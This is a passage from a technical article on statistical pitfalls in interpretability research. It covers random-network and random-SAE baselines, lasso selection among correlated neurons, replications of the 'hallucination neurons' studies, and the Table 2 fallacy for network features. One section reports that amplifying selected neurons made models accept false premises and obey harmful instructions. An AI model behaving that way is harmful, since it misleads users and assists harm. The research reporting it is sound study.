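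For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model read texts on which the latent fired and wrote a description. It then used the description to judge whether the latent fired on the marked tokens in other examples. In the largest model, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's AUROC was near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

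The control suggests that the random versions did so well because a latent that detects a single token is easy to describe. A latent can still detect a token in a random network, because the network gives that token the same embedding every time. One latent in a fully randomised model fired on "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen. It would probably score well in a screen for religious text.

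The later layers can preserve this structure. Suppose a token's activations are x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of what is present in the text and D contains a direction for each entry. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse list with new directions that an SAE can be trained to find. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve sparse structure and may even add some, but they leave open whether preserved or added structure explains their results.

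Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the description scores did not show. For each latent, they measured the entropy of its activation over tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on a single token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In the random networks, the entropy was mostly low and did not rise with depth. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, and some latents fired on many different tokens while still fitting their descriptions. They therefore do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Their result is about average description scores, which are poor evidence that a latent reflects something learned.

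### Randomising the SAE instead

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE, to test whether a result depends on what the SAE learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a preliminary experiment on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 features from a set of 3,200, most of which were rare. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, and checked whether each feature had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

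All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features, because with 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, many combinations of 20 directions come close to any given activation.

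For the main experiment, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of the model Gemma-2-2B. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction).
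- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when a latent fires are random, and only its threshold and direction can change.

The headline comparison is that partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with the single best latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The editing test changes latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, for example, but still gives French as its language. These scores do not all belong to the same partly random SAE, as the results for one common type of SAE show:

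| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Picking the best baseline separately for each measure makes the baselines look somewhat stronger than any single one is. Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, but across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gaps are small, though. On probing, where guessing would score 0.50, the frozen decoder achieved nearly nine-tenths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

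The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three versions to a feature screen, because a screen uses the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. In the other two versions the encoder trains normally, so each latent can learn when to fire. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal about direction. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, enough to bring a random direction to a similarity of about 0.6 with any chosen feature, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. But this turning cannot explain much of the editing score, which only fell from 0.73 to 0.68 when the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95.

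When an SAE's encoder was frozen at its random weights, only about 30% of the latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The best latents still predicted labels better than guessing, because their input was the activations of a trained network and because a few of 73,728 random firing patterns will follow almost any label to some extent. These chance associations come from the SAE's random weights rather than the sample of texts, so they would remain after a correction for multiple tests and in a new sample.

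### What each baseline can rule out

| What the researcher randomises | What a clearly better score rules out |
|---|---|
| The labels, by shuffling them across texts | A chance association in this sample |
| All of the network's weights | An association that an untrained network would also pass on from the text |
| All weights except the embeddings | An association that the embeddings already contain |
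| Part of the SAE | An association that partly random latents would also find in the same network |

A feature can beat all four baselines and still be mislabeled. For example, a latent labeled "reasoning" might only detect the word "wait", but do so better than any random latent. The baselines also take more computation for SAE latents than for neurons. For neurons, a researcher only has to run the texts through each random network, but for SAE latents, each random network needs its own SAE. The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours each on one graphics processor, so 20 random networks would take about 240 hours.

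A feature can be meaningful even if a random baseline matches its score. French and English texts share so few words that a random network could separate them almost perfectly, so a trained model's French feature has little room to score higher. The trained model may still use that feature to choose its next word. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly warns that layers that did no better than random networks on parts of speech still contain that information. Much of it is available from the token embeddings and survives passing through random layers.

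Trained and untrained networks can also produce similar results because averaging hides their differences or because there is too little data. Two SAEs with the same average score can contain very different latents, as the entropy measurements showed. In the sentiment test, the trained BERT's advantage over random networks grew in the later layers but was not statistically significant, though a larger sample might have confirmed it.

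A researcher can defend a particular feature by looking for behaviour that a random network would be unlikely to produce. For example, Templeton and colleagues' latent for programming errors fired on bugs in three languages, which a detector for a single token could hardly do.

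## Correlated features: when the named feature is one of many equivalents

A trained network can contain many features that carry nearly the same information about a label. Some selection methods select only one of these features, while others select them all. A classifier predicts the label almost equally well either way, so a good score doesn't show whether a selected feature has equivalents.

### Two features with one source

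Suppose two features are noisy readings of the same signal, and the label depends only on that signal. The features correlate at 0.95 with each other, and in the long run each correlates at 0.40 with the label. In one sample, chance makes those two correlations 0.41 and 0.40. With everything standardized, a linear regression gives these coefficients:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
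| Each feature on its own | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Both together, no penalty | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Both together, L1 penalty | 0.11 | 0 |
| Both together, L2 penalty | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The lasso and ridge regression both minimise half the mean squared error plus a penalty. The lasso's L1 penalty is here 0.3 times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and ridge regression's L2 penalty is half the sum of their squares.

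The lasso gives feature 1 a coefficient of 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11. Feature 2 can enter only if its remaining correlation with the label, after subtracting feature 1's contribution, is above 0.30. This is 0.40 − 0.95 × 0.11 = 0.296, so feature 2 gets a coefficient of zero. If chance had favoured feature 2 by the same 0.01, the lasso would have selected feature 2 and dropped feature 1.

With 400 texts, the difference between the two measured correlations has a standard error of about 0.014, and a difference of 0.005 is enough for the lasso to drop one feature. It would therefore name a single feature in about 70% of samples, each of the two equally often. Dropping the other feature barely reduces predictive accuracy, because the best combination of both correlates with the label at 0.405, compared with 0.40 for either one alone.

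Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, write that the lasso "does not care which one is selected" from a highly correlated group. In the extreme case of two identical features, only their total weight affects the predictions, and any split of a positive total between two non-negative coefficients has the same L1 penalty. The lasso therefore has no unique solution. The L2 penalty squares each coefficient, so it is smallest when the weight is split equally (0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0²). Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net, which uses both penalties and tends to keep or drop correlated features together.

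L2 has its own drawback for anyone who ranks features by coefficient. If twenty near-copies share a total weight of 0.4 equally, each gets 0.02 and ranks below an unrelated feature with a weight of 0.05.

Testing features one at a time names the whole group, but it exaggerates the number of separate findings. A hundred significant latents may all reflect one word, such as "the keys" in the GPT-2 study. (Knockoffs can instead miss every member of such a group.)

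### Repeating the selection

In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) proposed running a selection method on many random subsamples of the data and keeping the features it chooses in more than a set share of them. The repeated runs show how much the list of selected features depends on the sample.

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, note that the lasso's selections become less stable when predictors are correlated. If the lasso picks one of ten equivalent features in every subsample, and picks each equally often, each appears in about 10% of the subsamples and none passes a threshold of 60%. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes this problem for features that stand in for an unobserved variable. Researchers can avoid it by grouping correlated features first and counting how often the lasso picks any member of the group. *Quantifying uncertainty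 and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) instead compares the spaces that the selected features span, so a feature gets credit when a close substitute is selected in a subsample.

A selected feature can have near-equivalents even when the selection is stable. If the two features in the example had true correlations of 0.405 and 0.395 with the label, the lasso would pick the first one almost every time in large samples. The selection would be very stable, even though the omitted feature would predict the label nearly as well.

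### The hallucination neurons

The best-known recent case concerns hallucination, in which a language model gives a plausible but false answer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucination. They studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

They took questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For every neuron, they measured the size of its contribution to its layer's output relative to that of the whole output. They averaged this separately over the tokens that stated the answer and over the other tokens. They then trained an L1-penalised logistic regression to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, and called the neurons with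 positive coefficients "H-Neurons".

On new TriviaQA answers, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, 14 to 20 percentage points more often than classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. They also beat the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions and, in five of the six models, on questions about things that don't exist. In the sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier scored 43% on those questions and the random-neuron classifier scored 51%.

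Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons causally control "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even when the response is false or unsafe. They also argue that the neurons arise in pre-training, because the classifiers also worked on the models' base versions, before instruction tuning.

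The classification results are good evidence that a few neurons can predict wrong answers to trivia questions, but weaker evidence that these particular neurons are special. Beating random neurons shows that the selected ones are better than average, but a second set of neurons correlated with the first would also beat random ones. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, also warn that using one probe both to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe.

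The small number of selected neurons is partly a result of the method. A linear lasso can select at most as many features as it has observations. Gao and colleagues had 4,000 observations, two for each response. If the same limit holds for their logistic regression, they could have selected at most 1.1% of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, however many carry the information. They also chose the penalty strength partly by how well the model answered TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed, so the size of the set depends on that as well as on the neurons' link to hallucination.

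They report no comparison between their interventions and scaling random neurons. Tripling any set of activations could disturb a model, although random disturbance is a less obvious explanation for a similar trend on four different tests.

### Five diagnostics on two Gemma models

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version, MedGemma 4B, using TriviaQA, NQ-Open (a set of web questions) and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. The lasso kept two to ten neurons each time, and the resulting classifiers had AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97.

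The replication describes some of its detection results as exceeding the original ones, but the two sets of figures measure different things. Its figures are AUROCs minus 0.5, and the original ones are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons. The replication does confirm that a handful of neurons can predict wrong answers, very well on BioASQ and only modestly on NQ-Open.

They then applied five diagnostics to test whether the selected neurons were special:

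1. How many selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7, in either direction, with a neuron outside the set?
2. How similar are the sets selected from five bootstrap resamples of the data?
3. How many selected neurons also have the largest coefficients under an L2 penalty?
4. Does suppressing the selected neurons have more effect than suppressing random ones from the same layers?
5. Do the sets selected on different datasets and models overlap?

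The similarity of two sets is their Jaccard index, the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either set. These are the results of the first three diagnostics for Gemma 3 4B:

| Dataset | Selected neurons | With a correlate above 0.7 | Bootstrap Jaccard | Also in the L2 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

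Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one neuron outside the set. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the lasso picks representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, so the selected neurons predict hallucination but do not uniquely locate it. They present this as a refinement of the original claim and describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines. The conclusion is plausible, but each of the three diagnostics supports it less firmly than it appears to in the table.

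The count of 19 has no baseline, because the study does not report the same figure for randomly chosen neurons. With 348,160 neurons to choose from, most neurons of any kind might have a correlate above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half of the variance unshared. If a selected neuron correlates at 0.4 with the label, a neuron that correlates with it at 0.7 could have no association with the label.

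The lasso's selections agreed across bootstrap resamples more than arbitrary choices would. A Jaccard index of 0.47 between two sets of ten means about six shared neurons, and 0.69 between two sets of eight means six or seven. Random choices from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. However, the resamples had many texts in common, which raises the agreement.

If the selected neurons had many near-copies, L2 would divide the weight among them, which could explain the small overlap with the L2 list. But the overlap doesn't show that the neurons on the L2 list could replace those on the lasso list. To test that, a researcher could delete the selected neurons, refit the classifier and compare the scores on held-out data.

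Results from transferring the classifiers between datasets come closer to such a test. The sets selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neuron in common, yet a classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. One trained on BioASQ itself reached 0.97. Different neurons can therefore carry much of the same information, though in this case not all of it. (The transfer results came from separate runs, in which the selected sets may have differed somewhat.)

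### Whether suppressing the selected neurons did anything special

For the fourth diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 questions with five random seeds:

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

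They conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect that suppressing random neurons does not, but their figures don't establish this. On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4, a difference of one point, or five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the selected ones, but in the opposite direction.

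The significance test, McNemar's, compared suppression with no intervention by counting the questions that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The p-values were below 0.001 for TriviaQA and 0.026 for BioASQ, so suppression probably had an effect. Determining whether that effect was larger than the effect of suppressing random neurons requires a test of the difference between those two conditions, preferably with many random sets.

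The reported p-values may be too small. The drop on BioASQ is four or five questions in 500, which would rarely be significant. The test therefore probably pooled answers from the five seeds, and if the seeds reused the same questions, those answers were not independent.

Suppressing the "hallucination neurons" also made the answers worse, which fits their name poorly. The study's scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have lost accuracy by becoming more cautious. Suppression may also have damaged the model more generally, which Cavus and colleagues say they cannot rule out. They did not measure over-compliance, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the original study's main causal claim.

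### Overlap across datasets and domains

In the fifth diagnostic, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, with a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one, with a p-value of 0.0001. Both calculations assume that the lasso was equally likely to choose any of the 348,160 neurons. That is unrealistic, because the lasso is unlikely to choose a neuron that hardly varies while the model answers questions, whatever the label.

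Suppose only 500 neurons varied enough to be serious candidates. Sets of ten and four would then share at least one neuron 8% of the time by chance, so the single shared neuron would no longer be significant. The overlap of four neurons would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.000006. But the lasso might select those four neurons for many labels. A better baseline would be the overlap between sets selected for unrelated labels, such as whether the answer is a person's name.

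Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested transfer over a wider range of tasks, with five models and six domains that included law, finance, moral judgement and code. Their classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. When they repeated the selection with different random seeds, the selected sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.467, close to the bootstrap figures for two of the Gemma datasets.

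They conclude that each domain has its own population of hallucination neurons. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. In several of their domains, a "hallucination" is any wrong answer to a classification question, such as whether a sentence about a company is positive. If a model answers "yes" too often in one domain and "no" too often in another, a neuron that tracks "yes" will predict errors in the first and correct answers in the second. That could produce AUROCs far below 0.5, and their lowest was 0.21. Transfer between the three question-answering datasets in the Gemma study was better, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87.

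Setting the selected neurons to zero in three of the models changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.2 points, so an average effect as large as one point is unlikely. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the neurons as diagnostic markers rather than causal levers, and note that the original study measured over-compliance instead of factual accuracy.

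### Random neurons catch up on medical questions

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared selected and random neurons in three medical models and the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 21,000 medical questions per model. For each model, they picked the layer with the best detection score and trained probes on either the k neurons with the highest individual AUROCs or k random neurons from that layer.

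Selected neurons were clearly better than random ones only when k was below about 50. Near 300 neurons, selected and random sets performed about equally well. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.86, within 0.007 of the best probe for every model. A lasso over the whole layer kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer, so a lasso does not necessarily find a tiny set.

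Averaging explains how random neurons can catch up. Suppose every neuron is a weak reading of one signal, with a squared correlation of q, and their errors are independent. The average of k neurons then correlates with the signal at

√(kq / (1 + (k − 1)q))

If q is 0.05 for random neurons and 0.2 for selected ones, 50 random neurons reach 0.85 and 50 selected ones reach 0.96. With 300 neurons, the figures are 0.97 and 0.99. Selection improves each reading, but the improvement hardly matters once there are enough readings.

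Vankadaru and colleagues also ranked the neurons in a layer by two measures, raw activation and contribution to the layer's output. Probes based on the two measures had nearly the same AUROC, but the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons. If only one list had been published, whichever it was, readers could have taken it for the location of medical hallucination.

However, the signal shared by so many neurons may have little to do with hallucination. The questions came from four datasets with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, was wrong on 75% of the questions in one dataset and 7% in another. A classifier given only the dataset each question came from would have an AUROC of 0.76 for that model, and the study's probe reached 0.77. For the other two medical models, the dataset alone would give 0.72 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 and 0.80 for the probes.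 Many random neurons could distinguish exam questions from questions about research papers, so the convergence near 300 neurons may partly reflect the datasets. Llama provides stronger evidence of a hallucination signal, since its probe reached 0.86 and the dataset alone would give 0.67.

The interventions changed activations in the layer with the best detection score. Steering selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on the study's measure, and steering random neurons changed it by 0.008. The difference of 0.0042 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering after Holm's correction. Unlike the Gemma study, this one tested the difference between selected and random neurons, and the interval suggests that any average advantage was small. Some of the 16 comparisons had fewer than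 50 wrong answers, so each of those provides little evidence on its own. Vankadaru and colleagues also acknowledge that steering in several layers at once might work better.

### What localisation would need

A high score on held-out questions is evidence that a model's activations contain information about whether its answer is wrong, and that the selected neurons are enough to read some of it. Someone who only wants a detector can accept an arbitrary choice among equivalent neurons, as long as they stay equivalent. Two neurons that correlate at 0.95 on trivia questions may correlate much less on legal ones, so the detector needs testing on the kind of text where people will use it.

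Localisation is the stronger claim that these neurons, and not others, carry the information or produce the behaviour. To test whether only these neurons carry the information, the researcher can delete them together with their close correlates, fit a new classifier, and repeat. If the held-out score stays high for several rounds, the information is not confined to the first group. If the score falls to chance after one round, the first group differs from the rest, even if the choice of neurons within it was arbitrary. The researcher should then name the whole group and list its members.

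To show that the selected neurons matter for behaviour, a study must find that suppressing them has a larger effect than suppressing comparison sets of the same size from the same layers, with similar activity. Some of those sets should consist of neurons correlated with the selected ones, a comparison that Cavus and colleagues leave for future work. If suppressing the correlated neurons changes the behaviour just as much, the evidence supports a role for the group but gives no reason to single out the neurons the lasso selected. A null result is harder to interpret, because the rest of a redundant group may compensate for the suppressed neurons.

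## The Table 2 fallacy: reading every coefficient as an adjusted effect

A regression on many features gives each feature a coefficient that adjusts for all the others. Readers can easily mistake these coefficients for effects with the confounding removed. Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table in their papers often lists the coefficients from a single regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) introduced the name. It is a mistake because a coefficient depends on which variables the regression holds fixed, and the right ones to hold fixed differ from one feature to the next.

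### HIV, smoking, age and stroke

Westreich and Greenland imagine a study of whether infection with HIV raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. In their causal diagram, age affects smoking, HIV and stroke. Smoking affects HIV and stroke, and HIV affects stroke. Age and smoking are therefore confounders of the effect of HIV, and the researcher includes them as controls:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁·HIV + β₂·smoking + β₃·age

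If the diagram and the equation are correct, all three coefficients are causal effects, but they are not the same kind of effect:

- β₁ is the total effect of HIV.
- β₂ is a direct effect of smoking. It leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely.
- β₃ is a direct effect of age, and leaves out whatever age does through smoking and HIV.

Now suppose an unmeasured variable, U, affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient of HIV is still correct, because U is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed, but the coefficient of smoking is wrong, because U confounds the effect of smoking on stroke.

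The coefficient of age is also wrong, even though U is unrelated to age in the population. Smoking is a collider, a common effect of age and U. If age and U both increase smoking, then among people who smoke equally, older people will tend to have lower values of U, so the coefficient of age includes part of U's effect with the sign reversed. The coefficient of HIV is correct, but dropping smoking from the regression would confound it. The coefficient of age would still be biased, because age and U both affect HIV (U through smoking), which makes HIV another collider.

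### Two features and an unmeasured cause

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose an early feature A fires on the names of drugs, a later feature B fires on dangerous requests, and the output Y is the log-odds that the model refuses. U is another early feature, which fires when the user asks for instructions, and the researcher has not measured it. The relations are

B = 0.6A + 0.6U + noise

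Y = 0.5B + 0.2A + 0.4U

A and U are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The noise has a variance of 0.28, so B also has a variance of 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 1.

Raising A by 1 raises B by 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to Y. A also adds 0.2 directly, so its total effect is 0.5. B affects Y only directly, and raising it by 1 adds 0.5 to Y. The two features therefore have equal total effects.

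A regression of Y on A, B and U recovers the second equation, with coefficients of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. B's coefficient is its total effect, but A's coefficient is only its direct effect.

Without U, the regression uses A and B to stand in for it. Let p·A + q·B be the best linear prediction of U. Its covariances with A and B must equal those of U itself, which are 0 and 0.6. Since A and B have a covariance of 0.6, this gives

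p + 0.6q = 0

0.6p + q = 0.6

The solution is q = 0.6/0.64 = 0.9375 and p = −0.5625. Putting this prediction in place of U in the equation for Y gives

coefficient of A = 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.5625) = −0.025

coefficient of B = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9375 = 0.875

The negative p is the collider at work. If two texts have the same value of B but one has a higher A, its U is probably lower. Here are the results of all the regressions:

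| Regression of Y on | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.5 | |
| B alone | | 0.86 |
| A and B | −0.025 | 0.875 |
| A, B and U | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| True total effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The regression on both features makes A seem to have no effect on refusal or to reduce it slightly, when A matters as much as B. More data would not correct this. With 10,000 texts, the coefficient of −0.025 would be 7.6 standard errors below zero, so a researcher could report with great confidence that A reduces refusals.

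Controlling for A also makes the estimate for B slightly worse, even though A confounds B's effect. Without this control, the estimate is too high by 0.36, of which 0.12 comes from A and 0.24 from U. Controlling for A removes the 0.12, but it also removes the variation in B that comes from A. U then accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation, and the error from U grows from 0.24 to 0.375. Controlling for one confounder can therefore increase the total bias when another is missing.

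U could be, for example, a feature that the SAE missed and that therefore appears only in its reconstruction error, a neuron in a layer that the researcher did not record, or a property of the text that affects the output other than through the measured features. Controlling for a poor measurement of U would leave some of the bias in place.

The example treats A and U as independent, which would rarely hold in a network because all activations depend on the same text. If they correlated at 0.3, and the total effect of U is 0.7, the regression on A alone would give 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.71 instead of 0.5. Testing features one at a time avoids holding mediators fixed, but it does not adjust for confounders.

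### Ranking features by their coefficients

One form of the fallacy is to fit a single regression on all the features and rank them by coefficient. In the example, B would rank above A, with a coefficient 35 times as large in absolute value. The ranking would be wrong even if the regression included U, because it would compare a direct effect of 0.2 with a total effect of 0.5.

Rankings of this kind favour features close to the output. An early feature often acts through later ones, and a regression that includes those later features leaves this part of the effect out of the early feature's coefficient. If a feature in layer 3 starts a computation that a feature in layer 20 finishes, the layer 20 feature may get nearly all the weight. A researcher could then conclude that late layers determine the output, when the result partly reflects which features were in the regression.

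The sign of a coefficient can also mislead. Gao and colleagues selected hallucination neurons for their positive coefficients, which would exclude a feature like A even though raising A raises the output. Their later interventions could only test the neurons they had selected.

Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, advise against ranking the predictors in a predictive model at all, because the size and sign of each coefficient depend on which other predictors are included. Tennant (2020), in the slides *TABLE 2 FALLACY*, applies this to interpretable machine learning. A linear model is completely transparent in that anyone can read its coefficients, but reading them is not enough to know what they mean. A coefficient does have a definite meaning, as an association with the other predictors held fixed, so Tennant goes too far in calling the coefficients of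 predictive models uninterpretable. But a ranking of "the most important features" suggests a different meaning.

Arnold and colleagues mention some evidence of the same confusion in machine learning but do not review how common it is. The application to interpretability also rests on argument rather than a count of papers that have made the mistake. The argument is fairly strong, because features in early layers of a network affect features in later ones and no regression includes everything that affects the output, and these are the conditions that cause the problem.

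### Reporting the controls as findings

In the other form of the fallacy, the researcher fits a regression that is right for estimating one feature's effect, then reports the coefficients of the controls, such as topic or length, as further findings.

Suppose a feature fires on 80% of medical prompts and 10% of other prompts, and raises the error rate by 30 percentage points when it fires. A medical topic adds another 10 points by other routes. Because a medical topic also makes the feature 70 percentage points more likely to fire, its total effect is 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 31 points, about the same as the feature's. A linear regression of errors on the feature and the topic gives coefficients of 30 and 10, so a reader who takes both as total effects may wrongly conclude that the feature matters three times as much as the topic.

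The topic's coefficient may not be a direct effect. If most of the medical prompts came from a difficult exam, it would include the effect of the exam's difficulty. The feature's coefficient, like that of HIV in the stroke example, would still be correct as long as difficulty affected the feature only through the topic. A regression can therefore be adequate for estimating the effect of the feature it was built for even if its coefficient for a control is meaningless.

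The coefficient on length is especially likely to be misread as an adjusted effect because so many studies control for length. The preference study by Movva and colleagues fits a separate regression for each of 32 latents, so it has 32 coefficients for length. Each holds a different latent fixed, and a researcher who wanted to know the effect of length would have no reason to pick any of them.

This matters more in some cases than in others. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* measures the difference for a regression on nearly three million California births, designed to estimate the effect of preeclampsia (a pregnancy disorder with high blood pressure) on preterm birth. The estimate for one control, a previous preterm birth, rose by 10% when the researchers estimated it as a total effect. The risk ratio for alcohol abuse fell by 23% when they also adjusted for drug abuse, a confounder the original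 regression had left out. The estimate for the mother's education hardly changed, and a reader could not have told from the original table which of the three to distrust.

### One adjustment set for each feature

Westreich and Greenland propose fitting a separate regression for each total effect. Each regression has its own adjustment set, the variables it holds fixed to estimate that effect. For HIV, the set is smoking and age. For smoking, it is age alone, because HIV is a mediator. For age, it is empty. If U exists, the set for smoking must also include U, but the set for age stays empty because nothing in the diagram affects age. They also suggest the simpler option of reporting only the main effect and naming the controls in a footnote.

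In the network example, estimating A's effect requires no controls, while estimating B's effect requires controlling for A and U. One regression can't estimate both effects, because B must be included to estimate its own effect but left out to estimate A's. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a set of lecture notes from DAGitty (a program for analysing causal diagrams), concludes more generally that usually at most one coefficient in a regression is a total effect.

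Two neurons in the same layer are an exception. They cannot affect each other while the model processes a given text, because the layer computes them in parallel. One regression can therefore give the total effects of both if it includes their common causes and leaves out later features. This no longer holds when the model writes the text itself and the researcher pools activations over the whole response. A neuron active at one token can influence which word the model writes, and that word then affects every neuron at later tokens, including others in the same layer.

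The order of computation also limits which features belong in an adjustment set. While a model reads a fixed text, a feature in a later layer cannot be a common cause of an earlier feature and the output, so it does not belong in the earlier feature's adjustment set as a confounder. This rule alone would have prevented the mistake about A.

Choosing among the earlier features is much harder. Suppose a researcher has 32,768 latents in each of twelve layers, which makes about 71 billion pairs of latents in different layers. The order of the layers shows which latent in a pair could affect the other, but not whether it does. A latent in the last layer has 360,448 latents before it, and any of them could be a confounder. An ordinary regression with that many controls would need more texts than controls. A lasso could run on fewer texts, but it would drop many weak controls without removing the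 confounding they cause. Its choice among correlated controls is also partly arbitrary.

Controlling for everything would be unsafe even with unlimited text, because holding all the earlier activations fixed would leave no variation in the feature. In the example, B still varies because of noise that has no other connection to the output, so the regression can separate the effect of B from those of A and U. A network that reads a fixed text has no such noise. The variation has to come from a property of the text that affects the feature and influences the output only through it, and the researcher has to argue that such a property exists.

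A researcher can therefore realistically draw a causal diagram and choose a separate adjustment set for each feature on a shortlist of perhaps ten, but not for every feature in a full screen. They can still publish the full screen as a table of associations.

Comparing features across separate regressions raises one more difficulty if the regressions are logistic. Suppose half of the prompts are hard, and a feature is equally common among hard and easy prompts, so that difficulty is not a confounder. The error rates are:

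| | Feature off | Feature on | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 20% | 50% | 4.00 | 30 points |
| Hard prompts | 50% | 80% | 4.00 | 30 points |
| All prompts | 35% | 65% | 3.45 | 30 points |

The odds ratio is 4 within each group but 3.45 overall. A logistic regression would give the feature a coefficient of 1.39 with difficulty as a control and 1.24 without it, although there is no confounding. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026) warn in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* that a change in the odds ratio after adjustment does not prove that the adjustment removed confounding. The difference in error rates is 30 points both within each group and overall, so differences in probability are a better basis for comparing features with different adjustment sets.

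### When a joint regression is the right tool

None of this matters if the aim is to predict. In the network example, the regression on A and B explains 91% of the variance in Y. Replacing its coefficients with the direct effects, 0.2 and 0.5, would reduce that to 80%, and using the total effects, 0.5 and 0.5, would reduce it to 69%. Although the regression coefficients are wrong as effects, they predict Y best because they include the information A and B carry about U.

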